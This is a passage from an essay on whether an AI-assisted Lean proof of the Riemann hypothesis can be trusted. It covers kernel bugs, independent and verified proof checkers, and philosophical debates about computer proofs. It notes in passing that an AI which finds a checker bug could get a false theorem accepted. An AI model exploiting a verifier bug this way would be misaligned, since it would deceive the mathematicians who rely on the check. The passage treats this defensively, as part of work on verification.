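The five modules that needed a second run had hit lean4lean's limit on the number of steps. Each contained a proof that leaves a calculation to the kernel, and all five passed once Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the file because they didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. In both cases the checker failed to finish but didn't find a mistake. Declining a proof doesn't support it, though, so the evidence from con-leche comes from the newer version.

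Maier reports that by the morning of 22 November con-ron had also accepted the export. A second build, in a sandbox cut off from the network, had produced the same export. No checker had rejected the proof. The runs of the official kernel on the full export had still not produced a result, although the previous day's joint statement listed that kernel among the checkers of the export. Perhaps someone else's run had finished sooner. The missing result matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

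After Sernau and colleagues released their shorter proof on 25 November, Sutherland built and checked both versions. The shorter one is about 76,000 lines long, according to Artificial Wasteland.

### Bugs in the kernels

People had good reason to run so many checkers. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which made it worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

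The official kernel did not check one part of a complicated kind of definition, so a proof could hide a badly formed expression there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Nanoda did check that part, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. According to de Moura, the old nanoda would accept the expression hidden from the kernel. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

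Two months earlier, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had written in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that "AI output cannot compromise soundness", since the kernel checks every proof. This is true if the kernel works as designed, but an AI that finds a bug in the kernel can make it accept a false theorem.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued that a smaller kernel is better protection than independent checkers. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel let through, and he saw storing full proofs for other programs to check as a burdensome backup that may fail too. The bug was in the rules for complicated definitions that are built into Lean's kernel. Isabelle's users can derive such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic principles.

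Paulson is right that less code leaves fewer places for bugs. Lean's developers seem to agree, as they are now working on simpler kernels. But his account of how well independent checkers work was soon out of date. Two days after he wrote, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that Nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them.

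The episode matters for the Riemann proof because an author could trigger these bugs only by sending material directly to the kernel, without the elaborator's usual checks. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code also skips these checks. This is legitimate and can save time, but it removes a layer of protection.

Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

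### How much more checkers help

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. The Kernel Arena, a public collection of them, now has 36. Additional checkers help less if they make the same mistakes as the others.

Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that three checkers all accept the same faulty proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flaw that all the checkers share, so that they all accept the faulty proof together. If s is the chance of the shared flaw and e is each checker's own error rate, the chance that n checkers all accept is

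> s + (1 − s) × eⁿ

| Number of checkers | Errors independent | With a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 990 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 99,990 |
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | about 1 in 100,000 |

With three checkers, the shared flaw makes the risk ten thousand times greater than in the first calculation. Adding a second checker reduces the risk a lot, but adding more after the third has almost no effect, because the shared flaw keeps the risk from falling below 1 in 100,000.

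Checkers can share flaws, as Lean4lean's copied bug showed. An error in the formal statement would affect every checker, since each would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The independent column is also correct only if faulty proofs turn up at random. Someone who searches for a proof that two particular checkers will wrongly accept can succeed far more often than once in a million tries. The false Collatz disproof, for example, was accepted by two checkers with unrelated bugs.

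### Checkers with proofs of their own

Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three safeguards against bugs in a proof checker: testing it, writing an independent checker, and proving a checker correct. Testing helps least with serious bugs, because they tend to be errors the developer never thought of and so never wrote a test for. Carneiro's own checker began a long project to prove a checker correct. The project had not yet covered the relevant kind of definition when the Collatz bug came to light. De Moura thinks that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

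Breitner began looking for a quicker way in July. He first had Claude build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but these justifications made it too slow. Con-leche instead has a single proof, made in advance, that covers every file it could accept.

The idea is to translate Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each expression of that type becomes a member of the set. A contradiction becomes the empty set, so a proof of a contradiction would have to be a member of a set that has no members. If the translation works for everything that con-leche accepts, con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of a contradiction. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this eliminates the whole class of bugs caused by programming mistakes in the checker. It doesn't slow the checker down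 either, as con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, so some of the strongest support for Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a checker that Claude also wrote. This is less worrying than it sounds, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, and that check doesn't depend on trusting the author. But con-leche's guarantee therefore depends partly on the kernel it was supposed to back up. Even so, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could get through this way only if a bug in the official kernel had let through a faulty consistency proof, that proof had hidden an error in con-leche, and the Riemann proof exploited that error.

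Con-leche could also go wrong because of a bug in its compiler, the program that turns its code into instructions for a computer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both programs.

con-leche's proof still has to assume that set theory itself is consistent. Lean is based on type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced to avoid the paradox he had found in 1901 about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Most mathematicians avoid it with the axioms of set theory instead. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner that translates each system into the other. The translation from type theory needs a stronger set theory, with axioms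 for "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026) strengthen the connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* by showing that Lean's logic and the stronger set theory prove exactly the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be expressed in this language, so a sceptic who accepts the stronger set theory has no reason to suspect that Lean's logic proves more about the hypothesis.

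### What must still be trusted

Confidence in the Riemann proof still depends on several things, whether or not that makes the theorem empirical knowledge. The list below adapts the one in The Lean Language Reference to this case.

- Set theory with inaccessible cardinals contains no contradiction. Mathematicians have used the ordinary axioms for about a century without finding one, and have less experience with the stronger ones.
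- At least one of the checkers that accepted the full export worked correctly, along with its compiler and the computer it ran on.
- The programs that compared the statements worked correctly, and the theorem they compared was the one in the file that the checkers read.
- The people who vetted Mathlib's definition understood it correctly, all the way down to the zeta function.
- The people who ran the checks reported them accurately. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, to run his. But he also published the files, with digital fingerprints that would reveal any change to them, and instructions for repeating the checks. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can follow these without compiling Alpöge's code, so they don't need to trust a sandbox.

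## Whether relying on a computer makes a theorem empirical knowledge

Several items on this list are facts about machines and people. Nobody can deduce from the axioms of set theory whether Sutherland's computer ran without a fault on 20 November, or whether he reported its results accurately. If people's belief in the Riemann hypothesis depends on facts like these, that belief seems to depend on observation. Philosophers have argued about this since 1979, when the debate was about the four-colour theorem.

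### What the computer did for the four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colours to colour a map of English counties, and he wondered whether four were always enough. In 1879 Alfred Kempe announced a proof that they were. The proof was wrong, but its central trick remained at the core of later proofs, as Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) explains.

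Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with as few regions as possible. A discovery of Euler's implies that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. If we remove this region, the smaller map that remains needs only four colours. Kempe tried to show that we can always rearrange those colours so that one is free for the missing region. The original map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the supposition.

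If the region has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is free already. Suppose it has four, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Starting from the red neighbour, we collect every region we can reach by stepping only through red and green regions. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, we swap red and green throughout the chain. The red neighbour turns green, and red is free. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow regions starting from the blue neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow throughout that chain frees blue.

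A region with five neighbours may need two swaps. Eleven years after Kempe's announcement, Percy Heawood discovered that two swaps can interfere with each other and leave neighbouring regions with the same colour.

Later mathematicians replaced the troublesome single region with a long list of larger clusters, called configurations. The list must be *unavoidable*, meaning that any smallest counterexample would contain at least one configuration on it. Each configuration must also be *reducible*, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it. If both hold, there are no counterexamples. The basic way to show that a configuration is reducible is to check that every colouring of the ring of regions around it either extends to the inside or can be turned into one that does by Kempe's swaps. A ring of six regions has 31 colourings and a ring of 14 has 199,291, if we count colourings that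 differ only in which colour is which as one.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, cut the list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482, and used computers to show that each one was reducible. *The Four Color Theorem* (Lipton, 2009) says this took more than 1,200 hours of computing. They did much of the rest by hand. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's story that at an early talk, people over forty could not be convinced that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not be convinced that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

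The younger group had a point, because in the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found an error in the part done by hand. Appel and Haken corrected it. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) considered checking the computer part too, but they would have had to write a lot of code and type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. They decided it would be easier "and more fun" to make their own proof, which took them a year and needed only 633 configurations.

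Both proofs combined an argument that people could read with programs that they could not realistically check by reading. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to put the argument and the calculations into a single formal proof. But nobody has yet found a proof that a person can check without a computer. The newest proof, from March 2026, uses 8,202 configurations. Carsten Thomassen, who worked on it, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer.

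### Tymoczko's argument

Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) argued that Appel and Haken had brought experiments into mathematics. He started from three features of traditional proofs: they convince mathematicians, mathematicians can formalise them, and they are **surveyable**, meaning short and clear enough for a person to check in full. Appel and Haken's proof had the first two features but not the third. No computer had printed out all the steps showing that the configurations were reducible, and Tymoczko admitted that a printout would not have been much use to people anyway.

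His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The four-colour theorem depends on the claim that every configuration on the list is reducible.
2. Nobody has gone through a proof of that claim. Mathematicians believe it because a computer reported it.
3. The report supports the claim only if carefully written programs reliably give true results.
4. People know from experience that such programs are reliable, just as they know that a piece of laboratory equipment is.
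5. So mathematicians know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori.

Step 3 fills the gap in the argument from unread proofs. According to this step, a report that people observe could become part of their evidence for a theorem when they combine it with a premise about how reliable computers are.

Tymoczko's argument is also more modest than most attacks on a priori knowledge. *Revisiting "The New 4CT Problem"* (2024) points out that opponents of the traditional view, such as Mill and Quine, were usually motivated by a general hostility to the a priori rather than by the study of mathematics. Tymoczko started from one proof. Someone can accept his argument and still think we know a priori that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

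Tymoczko went further and denied that theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. That doesn't follow, because an empirical belief can be safer than an a priori one. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but thought that a computer's report of a proof may well be more trustworthy than a person's.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. They borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough. Appel and Haken could not check each step, but they knew why a list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. When Lean accepted the Riemann proof, nobody could do either, since Alpöge himself had not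 mastered large parts of it. So people relied on computers not only to check each step, as in 1976, but also to establish that the steps were enough.

Gonthier's formal proof changes step 3 without removing it. People no longer have to trust programs written specially for colouring maps, because a general-purpose proof assistant checks everything, but they still have to trust the proof assistant. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that any proof written in a proof assistant can certainly be formalised, because someone has already formalised it. He adds that some formal proofs are also surveyable, and that getting a proof accepted by a machine is usually harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician.

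### The replies of 1980

Paul Teller, one of Tymoczko's early critics, thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A person who can't survey a proof can't check it unaided, but in Teller's view surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. When a good mathematician produces an argument that Teller can't follow, the argument isn't a proof in some new sense of the word. Likewise, if a computer uses the same methods of proof as people do, its proofs are proofs in the old sense, and the possibility of errors only raises the question of whether those proofs are correct.

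Teller was right about the word "proof", and his point refutes Tymoczko's claim that mathematicians had changed its meaning. But step 5 is about how people know the theorem. Suppose an ordinary proof is locked in a safe, and a reliable friend who has seen it says it is correct. We then know the theorem only through the friend, even though it has a proof in the old sense.

Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. This argument has the same weakness, because it classifies truths, whereas Tymoczko was classifying people's knowledge of them. Swart makes a better point about proofs that divide a problem into cases. Such a proof has the same structure whether the cases are few and simple enough to test in our heads or so many that we need a computer. Tymoczko therefore needs to explain how knowledge changes from a priori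 to empirical as the number of cases grows.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker used this continuity against him. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, we can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and then multiply 50 by 101 to get 5,050. On their view, someone convinced by this calculation must believe that the method is sound, that she carried it out correctly, and that the answer she got was 5,050. The last two beliefs are about what happened on a particular occasion. If such beliefs make knowledge empirical, much of traditional mathematics was already empirical, and Appel and Haken's computer added nothing new.

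Detlefsen and Luker's argument is a good reply to Tymoczko's claim of novelty, but anyone who wants mathematics to be empirical can agree with it. They had no objection to proofs that rest partly on empirical grounds. Their reasoning would make every long proof empirical, with or without a computer, because a 200-page journal proof depends on its author having made no slips over several years.

The way to resist this argument is to deny that our evidence includes everything that has to go right when we reason. If every calculation also needed the premise "I made no slips", we would have to reason from that premise to the conclusion, and we might slip there too. We would then need another premise, that we made no slip in using the first one, and so on without end, so nobody could know anything by reasoning. At some point people must be entitled to rely on their reasoning simply because they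 reasoned well and had no grounds for doubt. Detlefsen and Luker are right that people have to avoid slips when they calculate, but it doesn't follow that "I made no slips" is one of their reasons for believing that the sum is 5,050.

Tymoczko could still reply that "the computer made no slips" is a premise when a computer does the calculation, even if "I made no slips" is not a premise when I do it myself.

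### Two accounts of learning from a machine

Kripke called it "just a mistake" to believe that if people *can* know something a priori, they *must* know it that way, and he used his example of the computer that finds a prime number to show why. The example also supports Tymoczko's answer, since Kripke thought that people who believe the computer's result rely on their knowledge of physics and of how the machine was built.

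This seems too demanding as a description of ordinary people. A child can learn from a calculator that 83 times 97 is 8,051 without knowing anything about physics or circuits. Kripke could reply that the child relies on something simpler, such as calculators having been right before. But she probably hasn't thought about that either. Perhaps she is entitled to trust the calculator without any evidence about calculators.

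The philosopher Tyler Burge developed an account of this kind, first for what other people tell us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lists him among the first to argue that our right to believe others does not rest on evidence that people are generally reliable. Many philosophers had thought that such evidence was necessary. In 1998 he extended the account to computer proofs. His principle, which Duede and Davey quote, is that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed". A mathematician's memory is one such resource, and so is her eyesight when she reads her own notes.

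The entitlement is *defeasible*, meaning that new information can take it away. If Appel and Haken had learned that their computer was malfunctioning, they would have lost their right to believe its output. Burge thinks this is compatible with a priori knowledge. A mathematician who recalls proving a lemma may be misremembering, but she doesn't have to test her memory before she uses the lemma. Similarly, Appel and Haken didn't need evidence that the computer was working properly, as long as they had no reason to think it was malfunctioning. Their justification therefore doesn't include the premise in Tymoczko's step 3, only the mathematical reasoning that the computer carried out for them.

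The comparison with memory has a weakness, though. We have to trust memory from the start, because even testing someone's memory requires remembering the question, but people came to trust computers after engineers had built and tested them. If we found a sealed box in the street that printed "this number is prime", we would have no right to believe it.

Duede and Davey grant that the tests were necessary. In their view, the tests establish that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and after that the reasoning itself is the ground for belief. We could compare someone who needs new glasses to read a proof. An optician tests her eyes and the lenses, but the results don't become premises of the proof. This reply is fair up to a point, but the person with new glasses can follow the proof, while the person who relies on the computer gets only its result. If we ask the computer user why she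 believes the theorem, she can't give the mathematical reasons and can only describe the program and explain why she trusts it.

### Opaque models and transparent checkers

Burge did not extend his account to every clever source. He imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations are so obscure that nobody understands the reasoning. If the genius has nearly always been right, we have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but not the a priori entitlement that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey think AI models are in the same position as this genius.

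Their condition for a priori knowledge is that the computer's work must be **mathematically transparent** to the people relying on it. They explain this with two requirements from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. People must know the rules that the program follows, and they must be able to see how its code carries out those rules. Appel and Haken's program meets both requirements. At any moment they could in principle have said which item on the list the computer had reached and what it was doing with it. (Duede and Davey describe the program as colouring 1,834 graphs, when it actually tested configurations for reducibility. Their argument is unaffected, since a person could follow either procedure.)

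A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training automatically adjusts these numbers to reduce the network's errors. Developers understand the training process and can print out the numbers, but they generally can't tell from them how the trained network gets from a question to an answer.

Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned to tell whether a graph can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake, even on graphs outside its training data. A mathematician gives it the 1,834 graphs, and it classifies all of them as four-colourable. She now has a strong inductive reason to believe the four-colour theorem, but nobody knows what method the network used, so nobody can regard it as having done her reasoning for her. Duede and Davey conclude that she doesn't know the theorem a priori.

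Suppose instead that the network picks out one graph as impossible to colour, and she confirms this by hand. She then knows a priori that the theorem is false. She got the counterexample from an opaque source, but her own check justifies the belief.

Something similar has happened with a real problem, the search for large cap sets. A *cap set* is a collection of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. For grids with eight coordinates, the largest known cap set had 496 points. Researchers had a language model write many small programs for building cap sets, scored the results automatically and fed the better programs back to the model, which eventually produced a cap set with 512 points. Duede and Davey hold that mathematicians know a priori that this set exists, because a person can easily check it. Checking it by hand seems harder than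 that. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and each pair has exactly one possible third point on its line, so someone without a shortcut would have to look up 130,816 cases. In practice a simple program would do this, which makes the case closer to Appel and Haken's than Duede and Davey suggest.

They then turn to proofs that are too long for anyone to check, and here they argue that mathematicians can get a priori knowledge after all:

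1. An opaque model writes out a complete proof in a formal language and stores it.
2. A separate program checks that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that every step follows by an accepted rule.
3. This checker is mathematically transparent. At any point we could say that it is now on step 15,435, for example, and is checking that the step correctly uses "A" and "A implies B" to get B.
4. The checker reports no errors, so we know a priori that a correct proof exists.
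5. If a correct proof exists, the theorem is true, so we know the theorem a priori.

Once a proof can be checked, the model's opacity no longer matters, because nobody relies on the model. If the model outputs a claim to have proved a theorem but can't produce the proof, there is nothing to check, and the claim is only inductive evidence that the theorem is true.

### What this means for the Riemann proof

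The work of Alpöge and Claude fits this pattern well, even though Duede and Davey were writing in 2024. An announcement by Claude that it had proved the Riemann hypothesis would have given people at best inductive grounds for believing the hypothesis, whereas the stored proof and the checkers could give them a priori knowledge of it. But some details of the case are less clear-cut than in the philosophers' example.

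Their checker approaches a proof "in exactly the way a human would". Real checkers take shortcuts, such as using fast routines for arithmetic with large numbers, and parts of the Riemann proof leave long calculations to the kernel. This doesn't seem to defeat the argument, because it only requires that someone understand why each shortcut is valid, and Lean's developers do.

Far fewer people understand a proof checker than believe the Riemann hypothesis. A checker is transparent only to those who understand it, so a number theorist who has never looked at Lean's code lacks the transparency that Appel and Haken had. She relies on the developers, and whether her knowledge is a priori depends on whether Burge is right about other people's words as well as about computers. It also matters that she learns what the checkers' output was. If she had only an opaque model's output stating that they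 had accepted the proof, Duede and Davey would have to say that her grounds were inductive. This is a reason to rerun the checks that Sutherland ran with Claude Code, as his published files allow.

The bugs found in Lean's kernel in July create a difficulty for Burge's account, which says people may trust a checker as long as they have no reason to doubt it. By November they did have a reason, since two checkers had recently accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The Lean and Mathlib communities based their case on the matching builds and the agreement of several checkers, rather than on an absence of doubt. Scientists reason about instruments in the same way.

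A defender of Burge can say that this evidence only removed a doubt. Suppose a respected expert tells a mathematician that step 40 of her proof contains a mistake, then explains the next day that he had been looking at someone else's paper. His explanation is empirical information, and she needed it to be confident again. But her reason for believing the theorem is still the proof.

She can go back to the reasons in her proof, but the people who trusted the checkers had only reports and a good understanding of why those reports were likely to be right. Tymoczko's description seems to fit them better than Burge's, because their knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical and very secure. Philosophers who find the comparison with memory more convincing will disagree, and probably no fact about Lean would settle this, because both sides agree on what the checkers did.

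### From people's beliefs to mathematics as a whole

Even if Tymoczko and Kripke are right, and everyone who believed the Riemann hypothesis in late November did so on empirical grounds, that would not by itself show that mathematics is becoming empirical.

Kripke's correction applies here in reverse. Some people know only from a computer that a certain number is prime, but that doesn't mean they couldn't know it any other way. Nobody can work out the mass of the electron by thinking alone, because the reasoning has to start from measurements. The Riemann proof starts from axioms and uses no observations, even if nobody ever follows it from start to finish. If an empirical subject is one in which observation is *needed*, unread proofs don't make mathematics empirical.

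Someone could object that a subject consists of what its practitioners know, so proofs nobody will ever read don't count. The objection is stronger because theorems depend on each other. Mathematicians have long proved results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is this". If a computer proves the hypothesis, they can drop the "if". But if they know the hypothesis on empirical grounds, because nobody has read the proof, they know the new theorem on partly empirical grounds too, even though they proved the conditional statement by hand. One unread proof can affect hundreds of theorems in this way. People still know each conditional statement just as they did before, though, and only their reason for accepting the hypothesis is empirical.

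Mathematicians often relied on each other's work before there were AI provers. The best-known case is the classification of finite simple groups. Until Axiom's recent formal proof, it rested on more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. Hardly anyone had read them all, but group theorists used the classification because they trusted the people who had written and refereed its parts. Paulson sees no reason to treat software differently, since mathematicians already depend on tens of thousands of pages of other people's work.

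The trust was not always deserved. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one large case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. For two decades, mathematicians who cited the classification were relying on a false belief about what their colleagues had done. Whether colleagues have finished a proof is an empirical question, but few people concluded that group theory had become an empirical science.

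But by 2004 each part of the classification had been followed by at least its author, so the community as a whole had the reasons even if no single member did. In November there were large parts of the Riemann proof that no person had followed. So a philosopher who thinks trust can pass on a priori knowledge but can't create it has a principled reason to treat the two cases differently.

Proof checkers also have an advantage over human referees, whose judgment is much harder to inspect. According to Plus Magazine, most people believe a new theorem "on the say-so of just a few people". Nobody can inspect what goes on in a colleague's brain when she reads a manuscript and declares it correct, so by the standard that Duede and Davey apply to neural networks, she is about as opaque as a language model. They could answer that we know roughly how she reasons because we reason the same way, and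 that she can explain any step if we ask. A language model can also explain a step, though it is harder to know whether the explanation matches what the model did. The line between colleagues and models is therefore less clear than they suggest. This doesn't weaken their case for proof checkers, since anyone can read a checker's code.

### How mistakes come to light

Calling a computer proof an experiment also suggests that it can go wrong the way a scientific theory can. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, even though the theory was internally consistent and the calculations were correct.

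Kempe's mistake was of a different kind. Heawood found it by studying the argument and constructing a case in which the colour swaps failed. Colouring maps could never have revealed the mistake, because the theorem is true and no map needs five colours. Similarly, mathematicians found the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by going through the manuscript, and Wiles needed another year to get around it.

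Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein emphasize the contrast between calculation and experiment. Shelley Stillwell, whose account Secco and Pereira discuss, held that a proof's result is part of what makes it that particular proof. If someone repeats a calculation and gets a different answer, at least one of the attempts was not a correct calculation, whereas two properly conducted runs of an experiment can give different results, and the difference may be a discovery.

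Stuart Shanker drew a sharper contrast between proofs and experiments than Tymoczko had. He argued that the two are entirely different, and that Appel and Haken had not proved the four-colour theorem because what they had described was an experiment. Secco and Pereira reply that a description of what the computer did is also a set of instructions. Anyone who started following them by hand would be calculating, not experimenting, even though nobody would live long enough to finish. This seems right, and it also applies to a checker working through the Riemann proof.

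Computers add one kind of mistake that is more like a laboratory accident. The mathematician Ellen Gethner recalls people asking in the 1970s what would happen if a surge of electricity made the machine miss the one configuration that mattered. Nobody can find such a fault by reading the program, because the program is correct. The remedy is to run it again, preferably on another machine, which Appel thought a sceptical reader could easily do. In this respect checking a computer proof resembles repeating an experiment, but the repetition tests the machine. If two runs give different results, mathematicians conclude that one of the computers went wrong, since the map cannot have changed.

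The Riemann proof is easier to recheck than Appel and Haken's because it exists as a finite text. In 1976 the computer kept no record of most of its steps. Anyone can download the file that the checkers read in November, and an invalid step in it would stay in the same place until someone found it. If a computer search found a zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6, the result would contradict the theorem. Mathematicians would look for an error in the search, then for a mistake in the formal statement or a bug that all the checkers shared, and finally for an inconsistency in the axioms. They could do this without observing the natural world, apart from making sure that their computers were working.

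## Evidence from tested cases compared with proof

People had been looking for such a zero for more than a century. Riemann calculated the first few zeros by hand, and by 2020 computers had checked 12,363,153,437,138 of them without finding one off the line. This record is a very strong example for anyone who thinks mathematicians should accept evidence short of proof. Mathematicians still called the hypothesis unproved, with reason, because other statements about whole numbers had passed very many tests and then turned out to be false.

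### Long runs of agreement that misled

Every whole number greater than 1 is a prime or a product of primes. Counting repeated primes separately, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three prime factors and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. In 1919 Pólya considered the claim that at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. For n = 10, exactly half do, since 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even number (1 has no prime factors, and zero is even). Testing every n from 2 upwards would reveal no exception until 906,150,257.

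Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that exceptions exist, and estimated the one he had located at about 1.8 × 10³⁶¹. R. Sherman Lehman found a much smaller one in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest in 1980. The claim fails only narrowly in that stretch of numbers, where those with an even number of prime factors lead by at most 829, less than one in a million of the numbers counted.

The Mertens conjecture had a similar history. It concerns a scoring rule for positive whole numbers. A number's score is +1 if it is 1 or a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if any prime is repeated. The scores from 1 to 10 add up to −1. The conjecture, which Thomas Stieltjes stated in a letter in 1885, is that the total up to n stays between −√n and √n for every n greater than 1. In 2016 Greg Hurst computed the total for every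 n up to 10¹⁶, and after the first 200 numbers it never reached 60% of the limit. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele had proved the conjecture false in 1985. They showed that the total must break the limit somewhere, without finding a number where it does, and nobody has found one since.

The logarithmic integral, the usual estimate for the number of primes, gives a third example. It is too high for every number that anyone has tested. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3 · 10¹²*, cite a proof by Jan Büthe that it stays too high up to at least 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count of primes overtakes the estimate infinitely often. The smallest known case is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, though there may be a smaller one.

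Riemann's formula for the gap between the count and the estimate shows why the count takes so long to catch up. The formula has one steady part, which keeps the count below the estimate, and infinitely many waves, one for each pair of zeros of the zeta function. The waves mostly cancel out. For the count to exceed the estimate, several hundred of them have to peak at nearly the same place, which almost never happens. Odlyzko and te Riele used an algorithm to show that similar waves must sometimes line up in Mertens's total.

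Pólya's claim and the Mertens conjecture are both false, but each would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician who trusted the tests of either one could therefore have come to believe the Riemann hypothesis, which may be true, from a false premise.

### What the computed zeros established

The computation of the zeros differs from these examples because its result was a theorem. The height of a zero is its imaginary part, which measures how far up the line it lies. Platt and Trudgian's program moved up the line, evaluating a version of the zeta function whose values there are real numbers. Whenever the value changes sign, the function has a zero on the line between the two points. A method of Alan Turing's gives the total number of zeros up to a certain height, on or off the line. If the number of sign changes equals this total, every zero up to that height is on the line.

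Rounding errors could make such a count wrong, so the program stored each value as a range certain to contain the true value. Earlier computations had covered nearly as many zeros, but Platt and Trudgian complained that it was unclear how their programmers had controlled rounding errors. The new computation took about 7.5 million hours of processor time and proved the Riemann hypothesis for every zero up to a height of about three trillion.

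Mathematicians could use this limited theorem in other proofs. If the whole Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in the estimated number of primes up to x is less than √x × log x ÷ 8π for every x of at least 2,657. For a million, this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 130. Johnston used the checked zeros to prove that the same limit holds up to about 1.1 × 10²⁶, without assuming anything about the other zeros (*Improving bounds on prime counting functions*, 2021).

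Checked zeros also help with the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Computers had already shown that every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes, so an odd number is the sum of three if subtracting some prime from it leaves an even number in that range. The checked zeros guarantee that such a prime exists for every odd number up to a certain limit. Harald Helfgott's *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) gave three values for that limit, depending on which computation of the zeros the reader trusted. The most cautious was 1.2 × 10²⁷. In these cases the tested zeros were used as premises in a deduction, not as evidence about untested zeros.

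Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, goes further and argues that the computations have removed most of the practical risk. A zero off the line beyond the first ten trillion would disturb the distribution of primes, but the effect would include a factor of about 10⁻¹³, and he believes current computers could not detect it. He asks whether the hypothesis is therefore "99.9999999999% proved", and answers "Of course not." There are infinitely many zeros, so twelve trillion is not a positive percentage of them.

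There was also a more specific reason to distrust the evidence from tested zeros. The number of zeros up to height t closely follows a smooth formula, and S(t) is the difference between the true number and the formula's value. Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports Odlyzko's warning that the zeta function's true behavior probably won't be visible until S(t) is routinely over 100. The largest value anyone had calculated was 3.345. By the rule Farmer gives, the typical size of S(t) would reach 100 only when t is so large that the number of digits in t itself has thousands of digits.

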